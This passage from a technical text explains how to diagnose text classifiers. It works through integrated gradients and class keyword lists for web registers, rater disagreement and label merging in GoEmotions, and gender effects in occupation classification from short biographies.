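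| Informational persuasion | sales pages, editorials | 44% | 6 | 528 |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches, TV transcripts | 26% | 23 | 195 |

Class size alone does not explain this order. Lyrical has the fewest pages and the best score, while Spoken has slightly more pages and the worst score. Opinion has five times as many pages as How-to but scores about the same. The rank correlation between size and F1 is 0.26 (1 would mean identical orders), but it rises to 0.89 without Lyrical. Lyrical's high score shows that a small class can be easy to classify, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant.

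The four smallest classes have the four largest standard deviations in F1 across models. Spoken has a mean F1 of 26% and a standard deviation of 23 points, which is large for a score that cannot fall below zero. This implies that some models recognised the class fairly well and others hardly at all. The figures would be similar if half the models had scored about 2% and the other half about 50%.

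Length may also make Spoken pages harder to classify. Repo and colleagues report that they average 2,047 words, against 468 for Lyrical pages. XLM-R processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its input covers most of a typical song but only the opening of a typical interview.

### Integrated gradients

Rönnqvist and colleagues identified the words that influenced the predictions using integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. Using the gradient alone as an attribution is simple but fails once the output has levelled off. If a model already gives a page a probability close to 1 of being a song, a small change to any word barely changes the output, so every gradient is close to zero.

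Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input *x′* that stands for the absence of information, and moving to the real input *x* in a straight line:

$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The change in the model's output *F* between the two ends is the sum of all the small changes along the way. By the chain rule, each small change splits into one part for each input number *i*:

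$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{dF(x(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha}_{\text{attribution of } i}$$

The part under the brace is the integrated gradient of *i*. The equation also shows that the attributions sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness.

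An invented classifier adds 1.2 to the Lyrical score for "lyrics" and 0.8 for "chorus", but caps the score at 1. For a page containing both words, both inputs are 1, and in the baseline both are 0. At a fraction *α* of the way along the path, both inputs equal *α*, so the uncapped score is 2*α* and reaches the cap halfway. The gradients are 1.2 and 0.8 before that point and zero after it, so each word's attribution is half its weight.

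| Method | "lyrics" | "chorus" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting one word | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 5 points the attributions in this example sum to 0.80, and with 25 they sum to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check the sum each time.

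Shapley values would also be 0.6 and 0.4 here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are zero and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley value of each input is one half. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

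A network represents each word of a text as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The baseline is harder to choose because no sentence is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero, and Rönnqvist and colleagues replaced every token with the same placeholder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the baseline and the path among the things that determine which features a method highlights. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, which changes the individual attributions but not their sum.

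Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to explain a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found that the classifier used the name "charles" as a spurious cue for yes-or-no questions.

### From single pages to a stable list

Rönnqvist and colleagues call their procedure Stable Attribution Class Explanation (SACX). After training each model, they ran integrated gradients on the test pages it had labelled correctly with a probability above 0.7. They rescaled the attributions on each page so that their squares summed to one, and kept the page's 20 highest-scoring words. For each class, they then averaged each word's scores over the pages where it had made the top 20. After 100 rounds, they kept only words selected in more than 70% of the rounds and that occurred in at least five pages.

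Rescaling makes pages comparable, but the scores no longer sum to a change in the model's output. A keyword's score of 0.5 means that the word stood out on its page, not that it raised the probability of the class by 0.5.

The filter on selection frequency was essential. Without it, the top ten words for Informational description included "lollies", "verdant", "gerald" and "exaggerating". Nine of the ten came from only one of the 100 rounds, and the tenth, "colin", came from three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 of the unfiltered list on average, and to rank 67,859 in the worst class. Informational description had the most stable F1 of all eight classes, so a stable score does not guarantee stable explanations.

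This is partly an effect of averaging. A word selected on one page in one round has an average based on one number, and with tens of thousands of rare words, some of those numbers will be very high. "Abstract" ranks high only if its scores are high across many pages. The rank of 22,940 therefore overstates how much the models disagreed about common words. A developer who trains a single classifier and averages its attributions will still get a list full of words that scored high by chance, and requiring a minimum number of pages per word would easily remove many of them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the training pages from that of the random starting values of the model's final layer, because each round changed both.

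*Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) combines attributions by counting how often a word has one of the three highest for a class. Counting favours common words, whereas averaging favours rare ones, so the two methods can produce quite different lists from the same attributions.

### Distinctiveness and coverage

Rönnqvist and colleagues scored the lists in two ways. Coverage is the average share of a class's keywords that occur in a page of that class. If *K<sub>c</sub>* is the set of 100 top keywords for class *c*, and *T<sub>c</sub>* its pages, then

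$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \frac{|K_c \cap t|}{|K_c|}$$

The same calculation on pages outside the class gives the cross-coverage, XCov. Distinctiveness compares the two:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{\text{Cov} - \text{XCov}}{\text{Cov}}$$

A simpler version of distinctiveness, which doesn't use the pages, is the share of a class's keywords that appear on no other class's list. The baselines were tf-idf, a weighting that favours words frequent in a text but rare in the collection, and a linear support vector machine trained on the same splits.

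| Source of the keywords | Unique to one class | Distinctiveness on pages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.6% | 44.3% | 10.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 91.4% | 39.9% | 10.5% |
| tf-idf | 29.9% | 43.9% | 10.4% |

A typical page thus contains about ten of the 100 SACX keywords for its own class and between five and six of those for another. These measures show whether the words separate the classes in the data, but not whether the classifier used them. The tf-idf list is built from word counts for each class, without a classifier, and it does as well as SACX on two of the three measures. Rönnqvist and colleagues also tuned SACX's settings on these same measures, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

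### Reading the lists

The last column below is the average selection frequency of the 15 top keywords that Rönnqvist and colleagues print for each class.

| Register | Mean F1 | Some of the top 15 keywords | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | 76% | faq, question, answer, forum, resolved | 98% |
| Narrative | 78% | bundesliga, afp, nba, reuters, zlatan | 97% |
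| Opinion | 55% | review, psalm, feminist, bible, thursday | 93% |
| Informational description | 66% | abstract, storyline, introduction, summary | 92% |
| How-to | 54% | how, diy, recipe, ingredients, preheat | 91% |
| Informational persuasion | 44% | description, isbn, product, book, buy | 89% |
| Lyrical | 82% | lyrics, poem, truth, yeah, tonight | 83% |
| Spoken | 26% | none | – |

Rönnqvist and colleagues regard the keywords as relevant because they match what linguists know about the registers. Someone diagnosing the classifier should be more suspicious, especially of Narrative. Most of its top words name sports leagues, competitions, news agencies, a football club and the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. The class consists largely of news and sports reports, so these names probably help its F1. But they don't make a text a narrative, since they would also appear in a column arguing that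 the Bundesliga has become dull and would be missing from a short story. As with the Christianity newsgroup, a developer who sees a good score has little reason to look for this problem.

The Opinion list mixes the subjects of several kinds of page. "Psalm", "bible", "testament" and "eucharistic" presumably come from sermons and religious blogs, which CORE counts as opinion. These words don't express opinions, and an encyclopedia article on the psalms would use them too. Four weekdays are also in the top 15. They may come from the dates printed on blog posts, although news reports often mention weekdays too. Deleting the date lines and retraining would be an easy way to test this.

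Opinion scores low despite having 2,800 test pages, and label overlap is another likely cause. Of the four words that appear in the top 15 for two classes, Opinion shares three: "blog" with Narrative, "tips" with How-to, and "review" with Informational persuasion. CORE puts personal blogs under Narrative and opinion blogs under Opinion. Henriksson and colleagues note that pages often combine Narrative and Opinion, and that opinionated and neutral writing are sometimes hard to separate.

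Informational persuasion seems to have a different problem. Nearly all its keywords are about selling things, especially books. Henriksson and colleagues print a page with this label that urges people to give up meat on Mondays. The page sells nothing, so a classifier that depends on "isbn", "product" and "buy" would probably miss it. To check, a developer could compute recall separately for sales pages and for other persuasive pages.

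### No keywords for Spoken

Spoken has characteristic words, so a lack of them may not be why the class is weak. On the same splits, the linear support vector machine's stable keywords for Spoken included "applause", "interview" and "hon" (probably from "Hon.", as politicians address one another). XLM-R did not rely on these words consistently enough for them to pass the filter.

The filter also depends on how well the classifier performs. SACX explains only correct predictions, so a model that recognises no Spoken pages contributes no Spoken words. If more than 30 of the 100 models failed in this way, no word could have reached 70%, however typical of speech it was. The support vector machine's list does not have this limitation, because the machine has a weight for every word whether or not its predictions are right.

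A rough calculation shows how much this matters even if every model recognises some pages. Suppose that a word occurs in *m* pages of a class, that it makes the top 20 whenever a model labels one of them correctly, and that this happens with probability *p*. Each page is in the test set about a third of the time, so the chance that a given round selects the word is

$$1 - (1 - 0.33\,p)^m$$

The word reaches 70% when it occurs in 4 pages if *p* is 0.8, roughly what one might expect for Lyrical, but only at 18 pages if *p* is 0.2. A word must therefore occur in far more pages to become a stable keyword for a weak class, so the empty list for Spoken partly reflects the same poor performance that its low F1 already measures.

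The rule also fails for the other classes. Informational persuasion is weak, but its keywords are more stable than those of Lyrical, the strongest class. Lyrical is also the smallest of the seven classes with a list, which suggests that stability depends at least as much on the number of pages as on how well the model has learned the class. Eight classes, one of them with an empty list, are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

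The group had run the experiment once before, in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), with another 100 models and a threshold of 60% instead of 70%. Spoken again had an F1 of 26% and no stable keywords. Interactive discussion shared 13 of its top 15 words across the two experiments, compared with only 4 each for Lyrical and Informational persuasion. Some words dropped out because of the higher threshold, but a small class's keyword list can change between experiments even when it is filtered over 100 models.

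### More pages, bigger models and disputed labels

Later classifiers offer better evidence about Spoken than the keyword lists do. Henriksson and colleagues trained a larger version of XLM-R on more CORE pages and reached a macro F1 of 74% on the main English registers, compared with an average of 60% for the eight scores from 2022. If Spoken had stayed at 26%, the average of the other seven would have had to rise from 65% to 81%, so Spoken almost certainly improved.

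They also trained models on French, Swedish and Turkish, which have very few Spoken or Lyrical pages. Models trained on only one of these languages did very poorly on both registers. Training on several languages together, which added the much larger supply of English pages, raised the scores considerably. This suggests that both classes are weak partly because they have too few examples. Giving rare registers more weight during training did not improve performance in their early tests.

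The labels may limit performance on the larger classes. None of the models that Henriksson and colleagues tried, whatever their size, got much above a micro F1 of 80%. They then used an automatic filter to flag the 24% of pages whose recorded label disagreed strongly with a model's prediction. A model trained on all the data had a micro F1 of 42% on the flagged pages and 89% on the rest. They conclude that ambiguity in the registers themselves limits the scores.

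The argument is partly circular, because filtering out pages where one model disagrees with the label will tend to leave pages where other models agree with it. Removing the flagged pages from the training data also lowered micro F1 on the full test set from 77% to 59%, so many of them must have been useful for training. The original votes are more independent evidence of ambiguity, since fewer than three of the four workers agreed on a register for 31% of the English pages.

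These errors now matter outside linguistics. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic register labels to describe web text in 193 languages, collected for training language models. If a register classifier misses interviews, a description based on its labels will undercount them.

### Explaining the errors instead

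Rönnqvist and colleagues point out that SACX could also analyse wrong predictions, but they did not try it. For Opinion, a developer would start with the pages that the models wrongly labelled as Opinion. If "bible" and "thursday" ranked highest, that would give some support to the suspicion about sermons and dates. Missed Opinion pages need a separate list. Because the task is multi-label, each register has its own yes-or-no score, so a developer would have to look for words that lowered the Opinion score as well as words that raised another register's.

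Spoken would gain the most. Under the present rule, a model that recognises few Spoken pages leaves few to explain, but it misses well over a hundred of them in each round. With 100 trained models, a page that nearly all of them get wrong is also a good candidate for a disputed label. If only half get it wrong, the error is more likely to depend on which examples were in the training data.

### Speeches in the Swedish parliament

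Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, built class explanations from LIME instead. Their classifier, a Swedish BERT model, predicted whether a speech in parliament came from the Social Democrats or the Moderates, the main party of the right. It was correct for 78% of the test speeches. Two people who tried 100 speeches were correct for 58% and 56%.

For each correctly classified speech, Saynova and colleagues took the ten words with the largest LIME coefficients. They added up each word's coefficients and divided the total by the number of times the word occurred in all 2,000 speeches used for the explanations. This lowers the rank of words like "and", which are common but seldom affect a prediction. SP-LIME, the method for choosing representative texts, had ranked many such words at the top. For the Moderates, the new list began with "left-wing government", "poverty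 alleviation" and "benefits dependency".

The lists also exposed a fault in the data. Saynova and colleagues had tried to remove references to parties and politicians, because naming the opponent reveals the speaker's party. Yet "moderate-led" and "kd", the abbreviation for the Christian Democrats, were among the top five words for the Social Democrats. They say they never meant the removal to be exhaustive. A developer who wanted a complete removal could add these words to the filter and retrain the classifier.

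They also asked whether the kind of word in an explanation predicts mistakes. They placed words on a scale from general to political, using embeddings trained on other Swedish text, and split the speeches by whether their ten LIME words were mostly on the political side. The classifier was right on 88% of the speeches with political explanations and 79% of the others. With 211 speeches in the political group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but speeches about policy may be easier to classify. The split is also of little use for finding errors, because the group with general words contains 376 of the 401 mistakes but also 89% of all the speeches.

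## Emotions in Reddit comments: telltale words and overlapping labels

In the register data, the smallest class had the best score and the second smallest had the worst, so the effect of class size was unclear. GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 English Reddit comments, is better suited to the question. Its 28 classes differ greatly in size, and its creators published figures on how well the people who labelled the comments agreed about each emotion.

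In *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues had three raters read each comment and tick any of 27 emotions they thought the writer was expressing, or neutral if they weren't sure of any. If no two raters chose the same emotion, two more read the comment. For training and testing, the researchers kept only labels that at least two raters had chosen. They then split the comments at random, using 80% for training and 10% for the final test.

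Their best classifier, a BERT model with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, had a macro F1 of 0.46. The table shows ten of the emotions. The test counts come from the documentation of SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions*, a later classifier for the same data.

| Emotion | Test comments | Strongest word and its score | Rater agreement (kappa) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 352 | thanks (75) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
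| Amusement | 264 | lol (66) | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Love | 238 | love (76) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Remorse | 56 | sorry (39) | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Fear | 78 | scared (16) | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Approval | 351 | agree (24) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Annoyance | 320 | annoying (14) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Realization | 145 | realize (14) | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Relief | 11 | glad (5) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Grief | 6 | died (6) | 0.10 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree on a label beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

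### Scoring a word

A simple way to find an emotion's telltale words is to compare how often each word occurs in comments with that emotion and in comments with the others. The ratio of the two frequencies is unreliable for rare words, because a word that occurs once in the whole collection seems to belong entirely to one emotion. Demszky and colleagues used a measure from political science, the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior, which corrects for this by adding imaginary text to both groups of comments before comparing them.

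Let *y<sub>w</sub>* be the number of times word *w* occurs in comments with the emotion and *n* the number of words in those comments. Let *y′<sub>w</sub>* and *n′* be the same counts for the other emotions. The prior adds *α<sub>w</sub>* occurrences of the word and *α*<sub>0</sub> words in total to each side. It is "informative" because *α<sub>w</sub>* follows the word's general frequency. The measure is

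$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w+\alpha_w}{n+\alpha_0-y_w-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y'_w+\alpha_w}{n'+\alpha_0-y'_w-\alpha_w}, \qquad z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y'_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

The table shows *z<sub>w</sub>*, which divides the difference by its approximate standard error. Demszky and colleagues treat anything above 3 as highly significant.

In a made-up example, the grief comments contain 1,000 words, six of them "died", and the other comments contain 600,000 words, 150 of them "died". If the prior adds 1,000 words to each side in the proportions of the whole collection, *α<sub>w</sub>* is 0.26. The two logarithms are −5.76 and −8.29, so *δ<sub>w</sub>* is 2.53, which means the odds of "died" are about 13 times as high in grief comments. Without the prior, they would be 24 times as high. The standard error is 0.41, and *z<sub>w</sub>* is 6.2.

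If there were thirty times as many grief comments and "died" were just as common in them, with 180 occurrences in 30,000 words, its score would rise to 28.5. A high score therefore means strong evidence of an association, and a large class supplies more evidence. Gratitude has nearly sixty times as many test comments as grief, which explains part of the difference between the scores of 75 for "thanks" and 6 for "died".

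Demszky and colleagues found that raters tend to agree most on emotions with strongly associated words, such as gratitude and amusement. Only two words, "died" and "rip", pass the threshold for association with grief, the emotion on which raters agreed least. The researchers suggest that people express some emotions less explicitly, so readers need more context to recognise them.

Some of the words do little to separate classes. "Not" and "don't" are among the top five for both approval and disapproval.

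### Size, wording and disagreement

Across the 27 emotions, the BERT model's F1 has a rank correlation of 0.44 with the number of test comments, 0.84 with the score of the strongest word and 0.93 with kappa. Class size therefore looks like the weakest of the three explanations, but strongest-word scores and kappa also correlate with each other at 0.81, presumably because raters read the same words as the classifier. The result also depends on how one measures agreement. Demszky and colleagues preferred the average correlation between each rater's judgements and those of the others, which has a rank correlation of only 0.69 with F1 and 0.85 with class size.

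Comparing pairs of classes is more informative. Realization has an F1 of 0.21 and remorse has 0.66, although realization has more test comments. Because the split was random, realization should also have two to three times as many training comments as remorse, so too few examples can't explain why it scores so much lower. Demszky and colleagues describe grief, relief and realization, the three emotions with the lowest F1, as the least frequent, but twelve other emotions have fewer test comments than realization.

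Gratitude and approval have almost the same number of test comments, yet their F1 scores are 0.86 and 0.36. *Opus Emotion 1*, opus-research's documentation of another classifier trained on GoEmotions, reports a similar gap and attributes it to the word "thanks", while approval has no comparable marker. But a strong marker isn't always enough. People often write "I hope" without being optimistic, and although "hope" scores 45 for optimism, higher than any word for remorse, optimism's kappa is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.51.

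For the rarest emotions, the number of examples clearly matters, but the scores are too imprecise to show how much. The BERT model's F1 of 0.15 for relief means it found one of eleven comments. Two later classifiers show how easily such scores change. SamLowe's RoBERTa model was scored first with the usual cut-off of 0.5 for every label, then with the cut-off that gave each label its best F1. *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) used a language model to write 300,000 utterances expressing the 28 labels, then trained a larger RoBERTa model on them and afterwards on GoEmotions.

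| Emotion | BERT (2020) | SamLowe, cut-off 0.5 | SamLowe, separate cut-offs | Shvets (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Relief | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Pride | 0.36 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Remorse | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Annoyance | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Realization | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Lowering the cut-off raised the F1 for pride from 0 to 0.58 without any new training data. SamLowe's model had given many pride comments higher scores than other comments, but never above 0.5. Developers who see an F1 of zero for a rare label should check the cut-off before they collect more examples. However, choosing the best cut-off for a class with only 16 test comments inflates the score.

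Shvets's gains for grief and relief come from finding four of the six grief comments and nine of the eleven relief comments. The larger network may have contributed to these gains, as well as the extra examples. The score for realization stays between 0.19 and 0.27 in every column, so neither a different cut-off nor hundreds of thousands of synthetic utterances improved it much.

### How disagreement limits F1

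Rater disagreement can limit a class's score no matter how good the classifier is. Suppose that 100 comments hint at a realization, and that each rater has a 40% chance of ticking the label for any of them. With three raters, the chance that at least two tick it is

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.35$$

About 35 of the 100 comments will end up with the label, and nothing in the text shows which ones. A classifier therefore gets its highest possible F1, 0.52, by labeling all 100, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.35. If each rater had a 90% chance of ticking the label, the highest possible F1 would be 0.99, and at 20% it would be 0.19. More training comments would not raise these limits, but more raters per comment would, because the recorded label would depend less on which raters read the comment.

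If a label is rare in the whole collection, its kappa in this example is close to the chance that a rater ticks it. Gratitude's kappa of 0.75 would imply a limit of 0.92, which matches the score of SamLowe's classifier. But remorse's kappa of 0.36 implies a limit of 0.45, which the BERT model exceeded with a score of 0.66. Real classes mix comments that nearly everyone labels the same way with doubtful ones, and a classifier can do well on the clear ones. Kappa alone is therefore only a rough guide to the highest score a classifier can reach.

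### Emotions that share a definition

Some of the disagreement follows from the definitions. The instructions define annoyance as "mild anger, irritation", so a comment that fits annoyance also fits anger to some degree. The definitions of grief ("intense sorrow") and sadness ("emotional pain, sorrow") also overlap. Demszky and colleagues averaged the raters' judgements of each comment and found strong positive correlations between annoyance and anger, joy and excitement, and nervousness and fear.

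Two emotion labels can be positively correlated because one rater ticks both when the writer seems to feel both, or because one rater chooses annoyance while another chooses anger. The raters disagree about the boundary between the classes only in the second case.

Demszky and colleagues also found evidence that the emotions are distinct. They randomly split each comment's ratings into two halves and looked for combinations of emotions that varied together across the halves. All 27 possible dimensions were statistically significant, so raters did not treat any two emotions as exact synonyms. However, a difference between two emotions can be consistent enough to pass this test and still be too small to determine which label fits most individual comments.

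The BERT model tended to confuse grief with sadness, pride with admiration and nervousness with fear. The confusion matrix for grief is based on six comments, and it counts every pairing of a true label with a predicted one. If a comment is labeled both grief and sadness and the model predicts only sadness, the matrix counts this as confusing grief with sadness, even though sadness was correct.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, avoided both problems by using 36,308 training comments with exactly one label. They grouped the comments by how similar their internal representations were in seven language models, without using the emotion labels. They ranked all 378 pairs of labels by how often comments with those two labels fell into the same group. The pair fear and nervousness ranked in the top three in every model, and grief and sadness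 ranked in the top eleven, although grief still had only 39 comments.

### Merging 28 labels into seven

If a classifier mostly confuses neighbouring emotions, merging them should raise its score. Demszky and colleagues merged the labels into the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered basic, plus neutral. Annoyance and disapproval became anger, nervousness became fear, and all the other positive emotions became joy. When they retrained the model, macro F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. They conclude that merging reduces confusion within the groups.

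Part of this rise would have happened even if no two emotions overlapped. In the first average, grief's score of zero counts as much as gratitude's 0.86, but after merging, grief is a tiny part of the sadness class. Weighting the original 28 scores by number of test comments within each group, then averaging the seven groups, gives about 0.50 without changing any prediction.

Larger classes are also easier to score well on. Labelling every comment as gratitude would give an F1 of 0.12 for that class, while labelling every comment as joy in the merged scheme would give about 0.57, since roughly two fifths of the comments are positive. The BERT model scored 0.82 on merged joy, so it improved on this baseline by far less than it did for gratitude.

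Disgust kept its old definition, so it is a useful comparison for the merged classes. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.53, while the F1 for neutral, whose definition also stayed the same, fell from 0.68 to 0.66. The merged classes gained more. For example, anger scored 0.57, while the three classes merged into it had scored 0.47, 0.34 and 0.39.

Iyer and colleagues separated the effect of coarser scoring from the effect of asking an easier question. They asked language models to pick one of the 28 labels, then mapped their answers to the seven groups. This raised the six larger models' average macro F1 from 0.24 to 0.36. When the models chose among the seven groups directly, the average was 0.34, so the coarser scoring accounted for the whole gain.

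A stricter test of overlap would be to merge the labels into random groups of the same sizes and check whether F1 rises as much. Iyer and colleagues ran a test like this on their groups of similar comments instead of on F1. Two emotions from the same Ekman family landed in the same group 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as two from different families. Random families of the same sizes almost never produced a ratio that high. The overlap is real, but much smaller than the rise in F1 from 0.46 to 0.64 suggests.

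### Words in the comments and words the classifier uses

Demszky and colleagues' word scores, like the tf-idf lists for the web registers, describe the collection, and a classifier might rely on other words. To find out which words it relies on, a developer would need to average a trained model's attributions by class.

Studies that use post-hoc explanations to diagnose GoEmotions classifiers are hard to find. The closest is *EmTract* (2021), which averaged SHAP values for each word in an emotion classifier trained on StockTwits, a social network for investors. The word "surprise" lowered the probability of the neutral label by 20 percentage points on average. That fits the idea that emotion classifiers rely on telltale words, but the texts and labels differ from those in GoEmotions.

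Shvets provides more direct evidence by having a language model rewrite synthetic utterances to make the emotion less explicit. For example, "I'm really scared right now", said by someone trying to land a plane, became "I'm not sure what to do." A RoBERTa model trained on the original wording had an F1 of 0.81 on the original utterances and 0.65 on the rewritten ones. The model evidently used the explicit wording, although even a person may not recognise the recorded emotion in some rewritten utterances. A developer could run a simpler version of this test on GoEmotions by deleting "thanks" and "thank" from the gratitude comments and measuring recall again.

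### Disputed labels

In an audit reported by The Next Web (2022), the data-labelling company Surge AI checked 1,000 random GoEmotions comments and judged 308 of the labels to be badly wrong. One example is "daaaaaamn girl!", which was labelled anger. Surge AI attributes the errors to the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and to a lack of context. All the raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw neither the forum a comment came from nor the post it answered.

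The company had a commercial interest in finding errors, and it didn't report how often its own checkers agreed. It also gave no error rates for individual emotions, so the audit can't show whether the emotions the classifier handles poorly have worse labels than those it handles well.

Its examples do suggest that some label errors raise a class's F1. "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." is sarcastic, but it is labelled love, and "favorite" is one of the five words most strongly associated with that class. If raters and classifier both respond to the word and miss the sarcasm, the prediction counts as correct, so love's F1 of 0.78 may overstate how well the classifier recognises love. The same may happen with swearing, which dominates the word list for anger. Surge AI found "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" labelled as anger, though it plainly expresses excitement.

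In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model from OpenAI, to revise the labels of 31 suspicious GoEmotions training comments. When they retrained a classifier on the revised data, its macro F1 rose by 0.002. The training set has 43,410 comments, so this result is almost no evidence of what a full correction would achieve.

Their main experiment shows how much a label's meaning depends on the collection. They trained one network with separate outputs for GoEmotions and BRIGHTER, another emotion collection, and ran both on the same BRIGHTER texts. The BRIGHTER output classified 71% of the texts as fearful and the GoEmotions output 8%, although the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order. Most of the difference seems to come from fear being much rarer in GoEmotions, which made that output less likely to predict it. GoEmotions also has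 a separate nervousness label that could cover milder cases, but counting nervousness as fear barely reduced the difference.

### Language models with no training examples

A large language model that classifies comments from a list of label names has not learned the classes from GoEmotions' unequal numbers of training examples, so if the same emotions are still difficult, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label 2,000 comments 40 times each. For each emotion, they correlated the share of a model's answers that named it with the share of raters who chose it.

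The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76 for gratitude and between 0.48 and 0.66 for love, but at most 0.15 for approval and 0.18 for realization. The BERT model is largely strong and weak on the same classes. Inoshita and colleagues also gave each label a transparency score, based on how close its name is in meaning to its comments and how many of them contain a word from an emotion dictionary. The score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the agreement between models and raters. For the dictionary part alone, the correlation was only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance, so a list of emotion words doesn't predict the difficult classes well.

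Disagreement among raters doesn't explain all of the language models' errors. Even on comments where every rater chose the same emotion, the distribution of the models' answers differed from the raters' by 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.10 for SamLowe's classifier, which was trained on GoEmotions labels. Three of the four language models also chose disapproval and annoyance too often and neutral too rarely. Training on GoEmotions seems to teach a classifier the raters' habits as well as the emotions.

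Iyer and colleagues found something similar in smaller models, whose internal representations contained more information about the labels than their answers did. With the full list of labels in the prompt, the seven models had macro F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.29. A linear classifier trained on their internal representations scored between 0.36 and 0.40.

Newer systems have closed much of the gap with classifiers trained on a specific dataset, but not on GoEmotions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Luna and four other systems with classifiers trained on each of ten emotion datasets, using only joy, sadness, anger and fear. The three best systems without this training were on average about 0.01 macro F1 behind. The trained classifiers won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions. It is the largest of the ten datasets,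 which favours trained classifiers. Its merged labels may also contribute, since the paper used the official grouping, in which approval, caring and desire all count as joy. A language model given only the word "joy" is unlikely to apply it to a comment that simply agrees with someone.

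## Occupations in short biographies: why one class and not its neighbour

Many errors on GoEmotions fell between neighbouring labels, such as grief and sadness. A list of words for each class does little to explain these errors, because neighbouring labels share much of their vocabulary. A contrastive explanation compares the two classes directly. Researchers developed one of the main methods for computing such explanations partly on the task of classifying short biographies by occupation.

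### A label from the first sentence

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the BIOS collection from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2018. They looked for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They took the label from that first sentence and gave the classifier only the rest. The collection has 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They also recorded each person's gender, as male or female only, from the pronouns.

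This procedure creates label errors. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that the fashion model class included texts that begin by calling an actor "a model vegetarian" or Justin Bieber "a role model". They dropped the class and worked with the other 27.

A logistic regression on word counts correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were only 14.6% of the surgeons, so recall for the whole class was 69%, close to the figure for men. If the classifier had recognised women as often as men, recall for the class would have risen by 2.4 points. Per-class recall can therefore look acceptable while the classifier does badly on a minority within the class.

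The same pattern held across occupations, with the classifier doing better on women relative to men where women made up a larger share of the occupation (a correlation of 0.85). Class size matters too. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) trained classifiers on samples of different sizes and found reasonable F1 scores for physicians at every size, but 10,000 biographies were too few for surgeons. A random sample of that size would contain about 330 surgeons.

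To test whether gendered words affected the predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she". The word-count classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies. The swap corrected the predictions for 7.1% of male paralegals, who had been labelled attorney, 14.7% of female rappers, who had been labelled model, and 3.8% of female surgeons, who had been labelled physician.

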